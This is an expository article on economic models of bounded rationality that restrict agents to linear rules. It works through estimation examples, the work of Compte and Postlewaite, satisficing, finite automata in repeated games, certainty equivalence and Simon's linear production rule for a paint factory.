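# Restricting agents to linear rules: what models of bounded rationality gain and lose

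## What does it mean to restrict an agent to linear rules?

In economics, bounded rationality is the study of choice by people and firms ("agents") whose knowledge and ability to calculate are limited. In the standard economic model, by contrast, the agent knows every available option and ranks them all consistently. *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (Rubinstein, 1998) spells out that this agent also calculates without limit and without mistakes. One common way to relax these assumptions is to restrict the behaviours the agent can choose from, very often to linear rules alone. In a linear rule, the action equals a constant plus a weighted sum of what the agent has observed. A shop that orders 20 loaves plus half of yesterday's sales follows a linear rule, and so does a bidder who always offers 90% of what an object seems to be worth.

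Economists have used restrictions of this kind to study auctions, the spread of opinions, saving and forecasting. The restriction makes models easier to solve, and its defenders argue that it also makes the agents more believable. Both claims depend on what the modeller takes away from the agent, as a small estimation problem shows.

### The parts of a decision problem

In *Cautiousness*, Compte and Postlewaite (2012) consider an agent who must estimate a number that is hard to judge, such as the quantity of oil in a field or the number of coins in a jar. The true number is the state, s. The agent sees only an observation x, which equals s plus an error. The agent then takes an action, which here means reporting a number, and suffers a loss equal to the square of the difference between the action and s.

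The environment is the joint probability distribution of the state and the observation, or how often each combination of the two occurs. Suppose the state s is normally distributed (a bell curve) with mean 10 and variance 4, and the observation error is independent of s and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. States then typically lie within about 2 of the mean, and observations within about 1 of the true state.

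A rule is a function that specifies in advance the agent's action after every possible observation x. Economists also call it a strategy. A rule's performance is its average payoff in a given environment. With squared loss, high performance means a low mean squared error. Full maximisation means choosing the best rule among all possible functions of x. For squared loss, the best rule is to report, after each x, the average value of s across all the occasions that produce that x, which statisticians call the conditional expectation. Oppenheim and Verghese (2010) derive this well-known result in *Estimation with Minimum Mean Square Error*, a chapter of an engineering course text.

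A rule class is the set of rules the modeller lets the agent choose from. The loss from the restriction is the difference in performance between the best rule in the class and the best rule overall.

### Three rule classes compared

Suppose first that the agent may only subtract a constant c from the observation. The action then differs from the state by the observation error minus c, and the mean squared difference is 1 + c². The best constant is therefore 0, so the agent's action equals the observation and has a mean squared error of 1.

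Oppenheim and Verghese show that the best linear rule starts from the mean of s and adds a multiple of x minus its mean. The multiple is the covariance of s and x divided by the variance of x. In the example, the covariance is 4, because the error is independent of the state, and the variance of x is 4 + 1 = 5. The best linear rule is thus 10 + 0.8(x − 10), and its mean squared error is 0.8. The rule moves every observation a fifth of the way back towards 10, since unusually high observations tend to include positive error.

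When the state and the observation are jointly normal, the conditional expectation is a linear function of x, so maximising over all functions gives the same rule and the same error of 0.8.

| Rule class | Best rule in the class | Mean squared error | Action when x = 14 | What the best rule depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract a constant from x | x | 1 | 14 | The mean of the error |
| Linear rules | 10 + 0.8(x − 10) | 0.8 | 13.2 | Means, variances and covariance of s and x |
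| All functions | 10 + 0.8(x − 10) | 0.8 | 13.2 | In general, the whole joint distribution |

The classes are nested, because subtracting a constant is a linear rule with a weight of 1 on x, and every linear rule is a function. Performance can therefore never fall as the class grows. Allowing the agent only to subtract a constant adds 0.2 to its squared error on average, but the amount varies with x. The expected increase after a given x is 0.04(x − 10)², which is 0 at x = 10 and 0.64 at x = 14.

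Mathematicians reserve "linear" for rules without a constant and call the wider family "affine", but economists seldom make this distinction. The constant matters, however. In the example, an agent who could only multiply x by a weight would choose a weight of about 0.99 and have an error of about 0.99, hardly better than taking x at face value, because a rule without a constant cannot pull observations towards 10.

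The agent must also choose the coefficients once, before seeing x. The best linear rule is best on average over all observations, but its estimate for a particular x may not be the best one for that x. Oppenheim and Verghese note that if the agent could reset the coefficients after each observation, it could put a weight of zero on x and set the constant equal to the conditional expectation, so the restriction would have no effect.

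Compte and Postlewaite assume that the agent does not know the environment but still identifies the best rule in the class and follows it. Learning is the natural explanation, but they do not model it. An agent with few rules behaves as if aware of only a few features of the environment. If the allowed rules only subtract a constant, the best constant depends on the errors and not on the distribution of s. The errors matter more when overshooting carries an extra penalty. If each unit of overshoot adds 2 to the squared loss, the formula in *Cautiousness* gives a best constant of about 0.36 for the example, and a larger one when the errors are more spread out.

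When agents affect one another's payoffs, how well one agent's rule performs depends on the others' rules. An equilibrium within the class is then a set of rules, one for each agent, such that no agent gains by switching to another allowed rule. *Plausible theories of behavior* (Compte and Postlewaite, 2011) defines equilibrium this way for models of reputation and cooperation. An agent might still do better with a rule outside the class, but the definition ignores this. When each class has finitely many rules, there may be no equilibrium unless agents choose at random among several of them.

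### Other meanings of bounded rationality

The phrase "bounded rationality" covers several departures from full maximisation. Rubinstein complained that it sometimes meant no more than "incomplete (or bad) models". Two of its uses are easy to confuse with choosing a best rule from a small class.

One kind of model concerns errors in evaluating options. The standard example is quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) explains that players in this equilibrium choose noisily, according to the payoffs, rather than choosing the best response with certainty. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) describes the underlying idea: players tend to make more errors when those errors reduce their payoffs less. In the usual "logit" version, the probability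 of an option is proportional to the exponential of the product of its payoff and a precision parameter.

When x = 14 and the estimating agent chooses between reporting 13.2 and 14, the expected squared errors are 0.8 and 1.44, respectively. With a precision of 1, the agent reports 13.2 about 65% of the time, and with a precision of 10, more than 99% of the time. The agent can choose any report but ranks the options imperfectly.

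Other models describe the procedure of choice step by step, and Rubinstein reserves the term "bounded rationality" for these. The best-known procedure is satisficing, which Herbert Simon proposed in the 1950s. His Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), describes an agent who starts with an idea of how good an alternative to look for, searches, and takes the first alternative that meets this "aspiration level". The level rises when good alternatives are plentiful and falls when they are scarce. A satisficer with x = 14 might start at 14 and work down in steps of 0.5 until the expected squared error is below 1. The search would end at 13.5, where it is 0.89. If the agent started at 12 and worked up in the same steps, it would stop at 13. The order of search affects the outcome, so a model of satisficing has to specify it.

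An agent who chooses from a restricted class of rules makes no random errors and does not search through options. If the class only allows subtracting a constant from x, the agent gives the same report every time x is 14. Frongillo, Schoenebeck and Tamuz (2011), in *Social Learning in a Changing World*, describe such agents as optimising over a restricted set of choices. Compte (2023), in *Endogenous Barriers to Learning*, connects this idea with a less famous part of Simon's work, the "considered set" of 1955, and treats the restriction as defining the strategies with which players gain experience. From here on, "boundedly rational" means optimising over a restricted set, as agents in linear-rule models do.

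The categories can overlap. Compte and Postlewaite allow for an agent who chooses from a small class of rules and also misjudges, with logit errors, which of them is best. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* discusses a related idea, which the statistician I. J. Good called type II rationality. Good's agent maximises expected utility after accounting for the time and effort of deliberation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* notes that economists commonly treat bounded rationality as optimisation under constraints, and both Good's agent and the linear-rule agent fit that description. The linear-rule agent differs from Good's in that it has only a small set of rules to compare, and comparing them doesn't reduce its utility.

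### Linearity as an assumption and as a result

A linear rule in an economic model may be imposed by the modeller or derived from the agent's optimization, and the formula can be the same either way. In the normal example, the agent could use any function and chose a linear one because of the shape of the environment and the loss. Simon's lecture mentions a similar result in factory planning, where quadratic costs make the best production rule linear. In such cases, linearity follows from fully rational behaviour.

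Frongillo and colleagues instead treat linearity as a limit on the agent. Their agents track a quantity that drifts at random over time, using their own noisy measurements and their neighbours' latest estimates. Making the best use of all that information appears to be extremely complex, so the model restricts the agents to linear combinations of what they observe. Frongillo and colleagues also point out that if the drift and the measurement errors are normal, the best unbiased linear estimate is also the maximum likelihood one (the value that makes the observations most probable), but the model does not require normality.

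Watching an agent in a single normal environment would not reveal which account is right, but watching it in a different kind of environment could. Oppenheim and Verghese work through a case in which the state is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1 and the error anywhere between −2 and 2. The best rule overall is no longer linear. It reports 0 for every x between −1 and 1, and moves the report by half a unit for each unit of x beyond that range. The best linear rule is x/5. For x = 1, the full maximiser reports 0 and the linear agent reports 0.2. Their mean squared errors are 0.25 and about 0.267, so the restriction raises the error only slightly in this case. But the behaviour differs in kind, because a full maximiser changes the shape of the rule to suit the environment, whereas an agent restricted to linear rules can change only the coefficients.

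Some models fix the coefficients as well. In one version of the model by Frongillo and colleagues, agents never change the weights they give to new measurements and to their neighbours' estimates. This is a stronger assumption than restricting agents to linear rules, because the agents don't choose which linear rule to follow.

### Realism and tractability

People usually defend linear rules as realistic, tractable, or both. Realism can refer to the agent or to the world. A realistic agent has roughly the knowledge and computing ability of the people the model describes. A realistic world resembles the one those people face, with its awkward distributions and many interacting parts. A model may have one kind of realism without the other. The normal example places a very knowledgeable agent in a very tidy world. Tractability is how easily someone can solve a model and trace its results to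 their causes.

Linear rules are tractable because, with squared loss, finding the best one means solving a set of linear equations whose only inputs are means, variances and covariances. A modeller who restricts the agent to linear rules can therefore drop the assumption of normality and still obtain an answer. Simplifying the agent in this way can allow the modeller to describe its environment more realistically.

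In his 1978 lecture, Simon described the underlying trade-off for management science, whose methods had to produce actual decisions with the computers of the day. Decision-makers can find the optimum for a simplified world or a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one. "Neither approach, in general, dominates the other," he added. Restricting the rule class borrows from both approaches, because the agent still optimises, but over a simplified list of rules, and the world need not be simplified. The result may be only satisfactory by the standard of full maximisation, as when the agent who can only subtract a constant has an error of 1 instead of 0.8.

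Simon also teased economists who insist that businessmen maximise while settling for theories that are merely good enough. An analyst choosing a class of rules likewise settles, to some extent, for one that is good enough. Compte and Postlewaite give no general method for choosing the class. They treat it as the analyst's choice, like the environment in a standard model, and accept that different classes could lead to different conclusions about the same behaviour.

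## Why restrict an agent's rules instead of assuming full maximisation?

Compte and Postlewaite think full maximisation is a poor default, even though it allows every rule and so spares the analyst from choosing a rule class. They gave their reasons in the draft papers of 2011 and 2012, and made restricted rules the central method of their book, *Ignorance and Uncertainty* (2019).

### What agents know and what they can compare

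In the standard version of the estimation problem, the agent does not know the state but still follows the best rule for the environment. However the agent came by that rule, following it amounts to knowing how often each state occurs and how large the errors tend to be. Compte and Postlewaite find this implausible, because people who cannot judge the number of coins in one jar are even less likely to know how the number varies from jar to jar, or how their own mistakes are distributed.

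Compte and Postlewaite argue that an agent without this knowledge could not find the best rule by trying them all, because there are far too many. In one of their examples, a buyer repeatedly decides whether to keep dealing with a seller, based on which past purchases were satisfactory. After 20 purchases there are more than a million possible histories, and a rule has to specify a decision for each. The argument is weaker in simple problems. An agent who sees one of 20 readings and makes one of 10 reports has 10²⁰ possible rules, but can look for the best report for each reading separately, which requires learning only 200 average payoffs.

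Even an agent who could find the perfect rule for one problem might not want to look for it, because that rule may do badly when circumstances change slightly. Compte and Postlewaite therefore expect people to look for rules that work fairly well across many problems.

Compte and Postlewaite argue that modellers who assume full maximisation run two risks. They may derive results that hold only for agents of unlimited sophistication, and they may spend their effort on minor effects while missing major ones. Compte and Postlewaite give the example of a group of people estimating the number of coins in the same jar. If they have less time to look, their errors grow. Full maximisers respond by moving their estimates closer to the average number of coins across jars, and in the limit they all report that average and agree perfectly.

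With a state variance of 4, as in the earlier example, the expected squared difference between two people's reports is 1.28 when the error variance is 1, rises to 2 when it is 4, then falls to about 0.3 when it is 100. For people who can only subtract a constant, the figures are 2, 8 and 200. Compte and Postlewaite regard the growing agreement as an artefact of assuming that everyone knows the distribution of coins. They accept that pulling an estimate towards the average makes sense when people have a reference point, but most people have no idea what a normal number of coins or a normal oil field would be.

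### A rule class that changes slowly

Compte and Postlewaite propose a two-tier model. Agents quickly adapt their choice of rule to the current problem, but the set of rules they consider changes slowly, if at all, in response to the whole range of problems they meet.

The buyer, for instance, might consider three rules: always buy, never buy, or buy until upset. Under the last rule, each unsatisfactory purchase upsets the buyer with probability q. An upset buyer stops buying and recovers with probability λ in each period. If a purchase is satisfactory with probability p, the buyer buys in a share λ/(λ + q(1 − p)) of all periods in the long run. With q = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, that share is 67% when p is 0.9 and 29% when p is 0.5. The buyer decides whether the rule is worth using with this seller, but does not tune q and λ to each seller.

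The rules available to an agent can affect which equilibria exist. Suppose that buying is worthwhile only if the seller makes an effort. If the buyer can only buy always or never, the seller has no reason to make an effort, so in equilibrium the seller is idle and the buyer never buys. Suppose the buyer can also use a third rule, which rewards effort with more sales. If the buyer's satisfaction also depends on something that changes over time, such as how well the product suits the buyer's taste, there can be an equilibrium in which the buyer uses this rule and the seller makes an effort. Never buying is still an equilibrium too.

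### Caution in three rule classes

The effect of enlarging a class of rules is easiest to see when overshooting is penalised more than undershooting. An example is the earlier estimation problem with an error variance of 1 and the same penalty of 2 for each unit of overshoot.

Suppose the agent compares only three rules: report x, x − 0.5 or x + 0.5. Their average losses are 1.80, 1.65 and 2.65, so the agent learns to be cautious and report x − 0.5. Compte and Postlewaite work out when this happens in general. Subtracting an amount γ adds γ² to the average squared loss. It also reduces overshoot by at most γ, and only when the error is positive, which is half the time. If each unit of overshoot adds β to the loss, subtracting γ can therefore lower the average loss only if β is greater than 2γ and the errors are sufficiently spread out. In the example, the agent would report x if the standard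 deviation of the errors fell below about 0.34.

If the agent can subtract any constant c, raising c slightly increases the loss at a rate of 2c and reduces it at a rate of β whenever the error exceeds c. The best constant balances the two effects, so it equals β/2 times the probability that the error exceeds it. This gives the earlier figure of 0.36, with a loss of 1.62.

In the last case, the agent can use any function of x. Compte and Postlewaite drop the overshoot penalty here to get a simple formula, but the same balancing argument works with the penalty included if the distributions are normal. The agent moves x towards the mean of the states and then subtracts another 0.35, which gives a loss of 1.34.

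| Rules allowed | Best rule in the example | Average loss | Best rule if the errors' standard deviation is 3 | Best rule if the mean state is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, x − 0.5, x + 0.5 | x − 0.5 | 1.65 | x − 0.5 | x − 0.5 |
| x − c, for any c | x − 0.36 | 1.62 | x − 0.44 | x − 0.36 |
| All functions of x | 10 + 0.8(x − 10) − 0.35 | 1.34 | 10 + 0.31(x − 10) − 0.40 | 20 + 0.8(x − 20) − 0.35 |

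The agent with three rules responds only to large changes in the errors. The agent who can subtract any constant responds to every change in their spread but ignores the states, and the full maximiser responds to everything. Compte and Postlewaite call the step to full maximisation questionable and its effect second-order in most applications. In this example, that step reduces the loss by 0.28, while moving from three rules to any constant reduces it by only 0.03. Their view fits better when the states vary widely. With a state variance of 100 instead of 4, the step to full maximisation would reduce the loss by only about 0.01.

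Modellers can also expand a class of rules by letting the agent use another observation, such as how sure it feels. Given one second to estimate the square root of 4307, most people would feel less sure of their answer than for the square root of 10020, which is just over 100. Compte and Postlewaite suggest treating this feeling as a separate observation and letting the agent subtract different amounts when sure and unsure. They also apply the idea to choices between a familiar option and one that is hard to evaluate. A risk-averse agent with noisy enough estimates does better by marking down the unfamiliar option a little. An observer might see this as status quo bias, although the agent is responding sensibly to its own errors.

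### Could agents behave as if they maximised?

Economists have long answered complaints about unrealistic agents by arguing that it does not matter whether people can do the mathematics, as long as they act as if they could. Milton Friedman gave the best-known version of this argument in 1953, with the example of an expert billiard player who makes shots as if calculating the angles.

Rubinstein gives a simple example in favour of assuming maximisation. A shopper who always spends a fixed share of income on each of two goods may be following a habit, but the purchases are exactly those of someone maximising a particular utility function. Even a satisficer's choices can look like maximisation if the satisficer always searches in the same order. If the order differs between long and short menus, however, the choices may not fit any fixed ranking of the options.

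People's choices sometimes fail this test. Rubinstein describes an experiment with holidays that all cost the same. Option A was seven days in Paris and four in London, and option B was the reverse. People tended to choose A when the third option was six days in Paris and three in London, and B when it was three in Paris and six in London. In each case the third option was clearly worse than the one they chose, so it should have made no difference. A smaller rule class would not by itself explain these choices either.

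Compte and Postlewaite object to how much the "as if" defence assumes, since full maximisers behave as if they knew everything about their environment. The agents in their own models behave as if they knew a little about it. The defence is more convincing for Friedman's billiard player, who has practised similar shots thousands of times and seen each result at once, than for someone bidding on an unfamiliar oil field.

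### Is the choice of class arbitrary?

A critic could also say that the analyst can get almost any result by choosing the right class of rules. The worry is serious, since adding one rule in the buyer and seller example made trade possible. Rubinstein mentions the idea that rationality is "the minimal discipline to be imposed on the modeler", without which there are infinitely many plausible models.

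Compte and Postlewaite reply that the standard model is ad hoc too, because it assumes a particular distribution of states and observations and treats it as certain. Suppose a modeller decides that the agent shouldn't know the mean number of coins. The usual remedy is to make the mean random and give the agent a noisy signal of it. But then the best rule depends on how much the mean varies and how accurate the signal is, and the agent has to know both. The modeller can add more layers of uncertainty, but must eventually stop and assume that the agent knows the last one. Compte and Postlewaite add that a given set of three rules could well be the best set for some distribution of problems, so assuming the set is no more arbitrary than assuming the distribution.

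In the survey *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory* (2021, revised August 2026), Rubinstein answers the charge in much the same way, arguing that every model makes very special assumptions and that without them there would be no conclusions.

This reply puts the two approaches on an equal footing but does not help anyone choose a class of rules. Compte and Postlewaite suggest that a rule is more plausible if it would still be the best in some environments when the agent had more rules to choose from, if it reflects a real limit on thinking, and if it applies to many situations for sensible economic reasons. They would reject a rule that picks one option when the second digit of a signal is odd and another when it is even, although it is simple to state.

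Researchers who study games by simulation face the same problem, since they can rarely include every strategy. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey of this work, says they commonly start with a simple strategy that has one adjustable parameter, such as how far to shade a bid, and then add other strategies step by step. A result that survives these additions depends less on the initial strategy. Simon wanted more than this, and in a 1996 letter that Rubinstein reprints, he told Rubinstein that economics had enough models and needed evidence about which ones were worth building.

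### How does the agent find the best rule?

Compte and Postlewaite concede that choosing the best rule from a small class also takes knowledge. An agent who can tell which of two rules is better behaves as if they could sort all possible environments into two groups, and every extra rule implies finer sorting. Compte and Postlewaite argue only that such an agent needs much less knowledge than a full maximiser.

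In Compte and Postlewaite's account, agents learn how well a rule performs by using it for long enough, so nobody has to calculate this in advance. In one version, players keep switching between rules and stay longer with those that have done better. But in the caution example, an agent who learned the true number after every estimate and compared the losses from x and x − 0.5 would need about 230 estimates to have a 95% chance of picking the better rule. If the agent rarely learned the truth, or if the environment soon changed, experience would be a poor guide even for choosing between only two rules.

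One remaining question is who optimises the class of rules. If agents choose it themselves, they need a way to compare classes, then a way to choose among ways of comparing them, and so on. Rubinstein discusses a similar regress for satisficing. Simon derived the aspiration level from the cost of searching, which makes the satisficer a maximiser in a larger problem. Rubinstein finds this interesting but unnecessary. A modeller can take the aspiration level as given, much as economists take tastes as given.

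Compte and Postlewaite rely on slow selection instead. They argue that a change that helps across many problems may well spread, though they do not expect anyone to find the best possible class of rules. In their example, an agent must decide which of two claims is true and can only be in a few states of mind, such as favouring one claim, favouring the other, or being undecided. Each piece of evidence may move the agent from one state to the next. They show that ignoring weak evidence improves average performance across a wide range of problems, because with so few states a weak signal can cancel the effect of a strong one. But ignoring weak evidence can also bias the agent's opinions, since the agent will never count the evidence for a claim if it only comes in small pieces.

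The standard model also has a regress, because an agent can be uncertain about the distribution, uncertain about that uncertainty, and so on. Both approaches have to stop somewhere, Compte and Postlewaite at a list of rules and the standard modeller at a distribution that the agent knows exactly.

### Limiting memory in repeated games

Game theorists had restricted agents' rules well before this, in games that the same players repeat many times. In 1981, Robert Aumann suggested modelling players as finite automata, which are machines with a limited number of internal states, an action for each state, and rules for changing state based on what the other player does.

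The usual setting is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Rubinstein's version, each player gets 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player 0. Full maximisers never cooperate if they know which round is last. They defect in the last round because no later round remains in which they could be punished. Cooperating in the round before therefore gains them nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

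In 1985 Abraham Neyman showed that limiting the number of states the automata can have makes cooperation possible. As Rubinstein explains, the players begin with a fixed series of moves that serves as a password. Remembering it uses up so many states that neither machine can also count the rounds and defect just before the end. Limiting the number of states restricts the available rules, just as allowing only linear rules does, and in this case it reverses the prediction.

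In Rubinstein's own model, players can use a finite automaton of any size, but prefer a simpler one if it earns just as much. This preference undermines the "grim trigger", a well-known strategy for sustaining cooperation in which a player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for ever. As Chen (2010) explains in *Bounded Rationality, Strategy Simplification, and Equilibrium*, if both players use the grim trigger, neither ever has to punish the other. Either player can therefore simplify their automaton by dropping the punishment state, which lets the other defect without being punished.

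Cooperation can survive if the players show at the start that they can punish. In one of Rubinstein's equilibria, both begin by defecting, and each starts to cooperate only after seeing the other defect. They then earn 3 per round on average. Against such a player, someone who always defects averages 2.5 and someone who always cooperates gets nothing. Chen proposes a more cautious form of simplification, in which players keep a state if dropping it would tempt the other to defect. The grim trigger is then stable again.

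### Choosing one rule for many situations

In *Rule Rationality vs. Act Rationality*, Aumann (2008) suggests that people develop rules that usually, but not always, give the best outcome, rather than consciously maximising each time they act. This is close to Compte and Postlewaite's point that people use the same rule for many problems. It also implies that a single poor decision does not show that the rule behind it is poor.

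Heller and Winter (2015), in *Rule Rationality*, point to a different advantage: a broad rule works as a commitment if other people can see that someone follows it. In their model, players first decide which games to treat as the same, and their opponents can see these decisions. The players then choose actions without distinguishing between the games they have grouped together.

In one example, two players face one of two games with equal probability. Both games give each player 9 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 9.5 in one game, a Prisoner's Dilemma, and 8.5 in the other, a Stag Hunt. If the players treat the games separately, they defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma and average at most 5. If they treat the games as one, they can cooperate in both and get 9. Defecting would then gain half a point in the Prisoner's Dilemma and lose half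 a point in the Stag Hunt, for no average gain. A player who started to tell the games apart would alert the opponent, who would respond by defecting.

All this depends on players seeing how their opponents group the games. Heller and Winter note that if players couldn't see this at all, every equilibrium would consist of ordinary best responses in each game. The players in their model also have no cognitive limits and may choose the coarse rule deliberately. So someone who follows a simple rule may be unable to manage a better one, or may benefit from being predictable.

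### Modelling the reasoning itself

Rubinstein wants economists to go further and describe how people reason. He thinks a good model of bounded rationality includes a procedure that makes sense and has some connection to what people do. Compte and Postlewaite's model probably falls short of this standard, because it does not specify how an agent finds the best rule.

One of Rubinstein's examples, based on work with Martin Osborne, is an election with candidates on the left, in the centre and on the right. Each voter asks two acquaintances how they intend to vote. If both name the same candidate, the voter assumes the election is settled and votes for their own favourite. If the acquaintances name different candidates, the voter picks whichever of the two they prefer. Centrists always vote for the centre.

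Suppose 40% of voters are on the left, 40% on the right and 20% in the centre. Rubinstein's equations then imply that about 24% of the voters on each side switch to the centre candidate, who wins with 39% of the vote against about 30% for each rival. In standard models, voters must work out the chance that their own vote decides the election, and Rubinstein sees no trace of such reasoning in real life.

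The procedure makes it easy to see why the least popular candidate wins, but it is fixed, so these voters would still ask only two people even if much more depended on the result. Agents who choose the best rule from a class can at least switch rules when the payoffs change.

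## When is a linear rule the best of all possible rules?

Restricting an agent to linear rules does no harm when no nonlinear rule would do better. Economists rely on two standard cases. In estimation, the best rule is linear if the loss is squared and the variables are jointly normal. In planning over time, the best rule is linear in the agent's forecasts if the loss is quadratic and the dynamics are linear, meaning that each period's situation is a linear function of the previous situation, the agent's action and outside events.

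### Squared loss and normal variables

With squared loss, the best rule reports the conditional expectation of the state s given the observation x. This rule is linear when s and x are jointly normal. To see why, let r be the error of the best linear rule, meaning the state minus the estimate. This error is uncorrelated with x, because otherwise a different weight on x would reduce it. Since r and x are also jointly normal, being uncorrelated makes them independent, which rules out non-linear dependence too. The average of r is therefore 0 after every x, so no function of x can improve the estimate.

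The argument fails in Oppenheim and Verghese's example, where the state and the noise are both evenly spread. The best linear rule, x/5, also leaves an estimation error that is uncorrelated with x. But that error averages −0.2 when x is 1 and 0.4 when x is 3, so an agent who can use any rule can predict part of the error and correct for it.

The normal result also holds with several observations. In the earlier example, the state has mean 10 and variance 4, and the observation error has variance 1. If the agent also sees a second observation whose independent error has variance 4, it should weight each piece of information in proportion to 1 divided by its variance, which gives 1 for the first observation, 0.25 for the second and 0.25 for the mean of 10. The best rule is then about 1.67 + 0.67 times the first observation + 0.17 times the second, and the mean squared error falls from 0.8 to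 0.67.

The best rule is linear under any loss that depends only on the gap between action and state, not just squared loss. Because r is independent of x, its distribution is the same after every observation, so the agent faces the same problem each time and solves it by adding the same constant to the estimate. This is why the full maximiser's rule stayed linear when overshooting carried an extra penalty, and only subtracted a further 0.35.

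A linear rule can also be best without normality. Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. After k heads in n tosses, the best estimate of that chance under squared loss is (k + 1)/(n + 2), a formula Pierre-Simon Laplace derived in the eighteenth century, which is linear in k. But such cases depend on a particular match between the distribution of the state and how the state generates observations, and most distributions lack it.

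### Quadratic costs and certainty equivalence

A firm must choose this month's output before it knows demand. Its loss is the square of the difference between output and demand, plus the square of the change in output from last month, because changing the pace of work is expensive. Last month's output was 100, and demand will be either 80 or 160 with equal probability.

The average squared difference between output q and demand is (q − 120)² + 1,600, where 120 is expected demand and 1,600 is its variance. The expected cost is therefore (q − 120)² + (q − 100)² + 1,600. The variance adds the same amount whatever the firm does, so the best output is 110, halfway between 100 and 120. The firm would choose the same output if demand were certain to be 120. This property is called certainty equivalence, which means that the best action depends only on the expected values of uncertain quantities.

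Uncertainty about demand does not change the firm's best action, but it raises the expected cost to 1,800, compared with 200 if demand were sure to be 120. If the firm could learn demand in advance, it would produce 90 or 130 and its cost would average 1,000, so a perfect forecast is worth 800.

In 1956, Simon proved a general version of this result for many periods. Theil (1957) showed in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning* that, under certain conditions, the best first-period action is the same as if every uncertain quantity were sure to equal its mean. The name "certainty equivalence" comes from Simon, although Theil had published a similar result in 1954, according to *Certainty equivalence*, a set of online notes.

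Suppose the firm plans for two months, with the same two costs in each. In the second month it will choose the midpoint between its first-month output and its latest forecast of demand. The best output in the first month is therefore 0.4 times last month's output, plus 0.4 times expected demand this month, plus 0.2 times expected demand next month. If expected demand is 120 in both months, the firm makes 112 units now, slightly more than before, because raising output now leaves less to adjust later.

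Theil's result covers only the first action, since later ones should respond to news. If a firm were certain of demand, it could also fix its second-month output today, at 116, but under uncertainty it should wait, and make 126 if its forecast for the second month rises to 140.

QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence*, a lecture from an open-source economics project, describes the general method in two steps. The agent first finds the best plan as if the future were known, then replaces the unknown values with the best forecasts. The first step depends only on the agent's costs and technology, and the second only on the environment. To predict how behaviour would change in a new environment, an economist therefore needs to redo only the forecasts.

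QuantEcon also checks the result numerically for an agent who tries to keep a quantity near zero. In each period, 90% of the deviation carries over, the agent adds a correction, and a random shock arrives. The agent's loss each period is the squared deviation plus the squared correction, and it discounts future losses by 5% per period. The best correction is about −0.52 times the deviation whether the standard deviation of the shocks is 0 or 3, though the expected loss rises with their variance. Hansen and Sargent, in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, found that the two steps also remain separate for agents who distrust their own model of the environment, and that this distrust changes only the forecasting step.

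Certainty equivalence makes the best action a linear function of the forecasts, but QuantEcon notes that the forecasts may be non-linear functions of what the agent observes. Suppose the firm expects demand of 160 if advance orders pass some threshold, and 80 otherwise. Its output then jumps from 90 to 130 at the threshold. The whole rule, from observations to actions, is linear only if the forecasts are linear in the observations, as they are when all the variables are jointly normal.

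Linearity and certainty equivalence often occur together, but either can hold without the other. The table compares the original problem with three variations. In the second row, the firm controls only its planned output, and actual output varies around the plan with a standard deviation of 20%.

| The firm's problem | Best output | Output if the firm treats the averages as certain | Is the best rule linear? |
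|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 110 | 110 | Yes |
| Actual output varies around the plan | 105.8 | 110 | Yes |
| Output cannot exceed 105 | 105 | 105 | No, it is flat above a certain point |
| A shortage costs three times as much as an equal surplus | 126.7 | 115 | No, its slope changes |

When output varies around the plan, a larger plan also means larger mistakes, so the firm plans to produce less. It still follows a linear rule, but the rule's weights depend on how variable output is. When shortages are costly, the firm produces extra as insurance, so it would produce too little if it treated demand as certain. Precautionary saving works similarly, and a model with quadratic utility cannot produce it.

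### A production rule for a paint factory

Simon's theorem came out of a practical project. The historian of economics Klein, in *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies at the Carnegie Institute*, describes how the US military paid researchers at the Carnegie Institute of Technology to find better ways to plan production. In an early study for the Air Force, Simon and the engineer and economist Charles Holt looked at a truck assembly plant. Simon started with linear equations that engineers could already solve easily and asked when the best production plan would follow them. He concluded that costs had to be quadratic.

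From 1952 the Navy funded a larger project, led by Holt. The team interviewed managers at 15 companies and chose to work with a paint factory in Springdale, Pennsylvania. The factory regularly made about 1,500 items, many with highly seasonal sales, and supplied 27 warehouses and stores. Its managers had to decide each month how much to produce and how many people to employ. Matching production closely to sales would mean repeatedly hiring and dismissing workers, while keeping production steady would cause stocks to pile up in some months and run out in others.

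The planning rule had to be simple enough for a manager with a desk calculator. Carnegie itself had no working electronic computer in 1955. The team could not find the best rule for the factory's true costs, so they approximated the costs with a quadratic function. In a memo that Klein quotes, they wrote that this made the problem much simpler "at a relatively small cost in accuracy".

Gelders, in *A Tutorial on Production Models*, sets out the cost function. Payroll costs are proportional to the workforce. Hiring and layoff costs are proportional to the square of the change in the workforce, so that dismissing 20 people costs four times as much as dismissing 10, and exactly as much as hiring 20. Overtime costs depend mainly on the square of the gap between production and what the workforce can make in normal hours. Inventory costs depend on the square of the gap between the stock and a target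 that varies with sales. Minimising the total over the planning period gives a production rule of this form:

production = constant + a × (last month's workforce) − b × (last month's stock) + a weighted sum of sales forecasts for the next 12 months

A second rule of the same form sets the workforce. *Derivation of a Linear Decision Rule for Production and Employment* (Holt, Modigliani and Muth, 1956) shows how to calculate the weights for any set of costs. According to Klein, the calculation took about three hours with a desk calculator, after which each month's decisions took five minutes. Because of certainty equivalence, the managers needed only a single sales forecast for each month, not a probability distribution.

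Holt, Modigliani and Simon (1955), in *A Linear Decision Rule for Production and Employment Scheduling*, compared their rule with the rules of thumb that managers already used. Both prescribe an action for each set of circumstances, but the new rule was the best possible within the quadratic model. Simon later described its solutions to the real problem as "at best, satisfactory". He also acknowledged, in a passage that Klein quotes, that a quadratic function does not capture the asymmetry of real costs, such as the difference between the cost of running out of paint and the cost of having too much.

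The team estimated that using the rule for six years would have cut the factory's costs by 8.5% a year compared with the managers' actual decisions. Holt and colleagues reported that independent cost estimates also showed a significant improvement.

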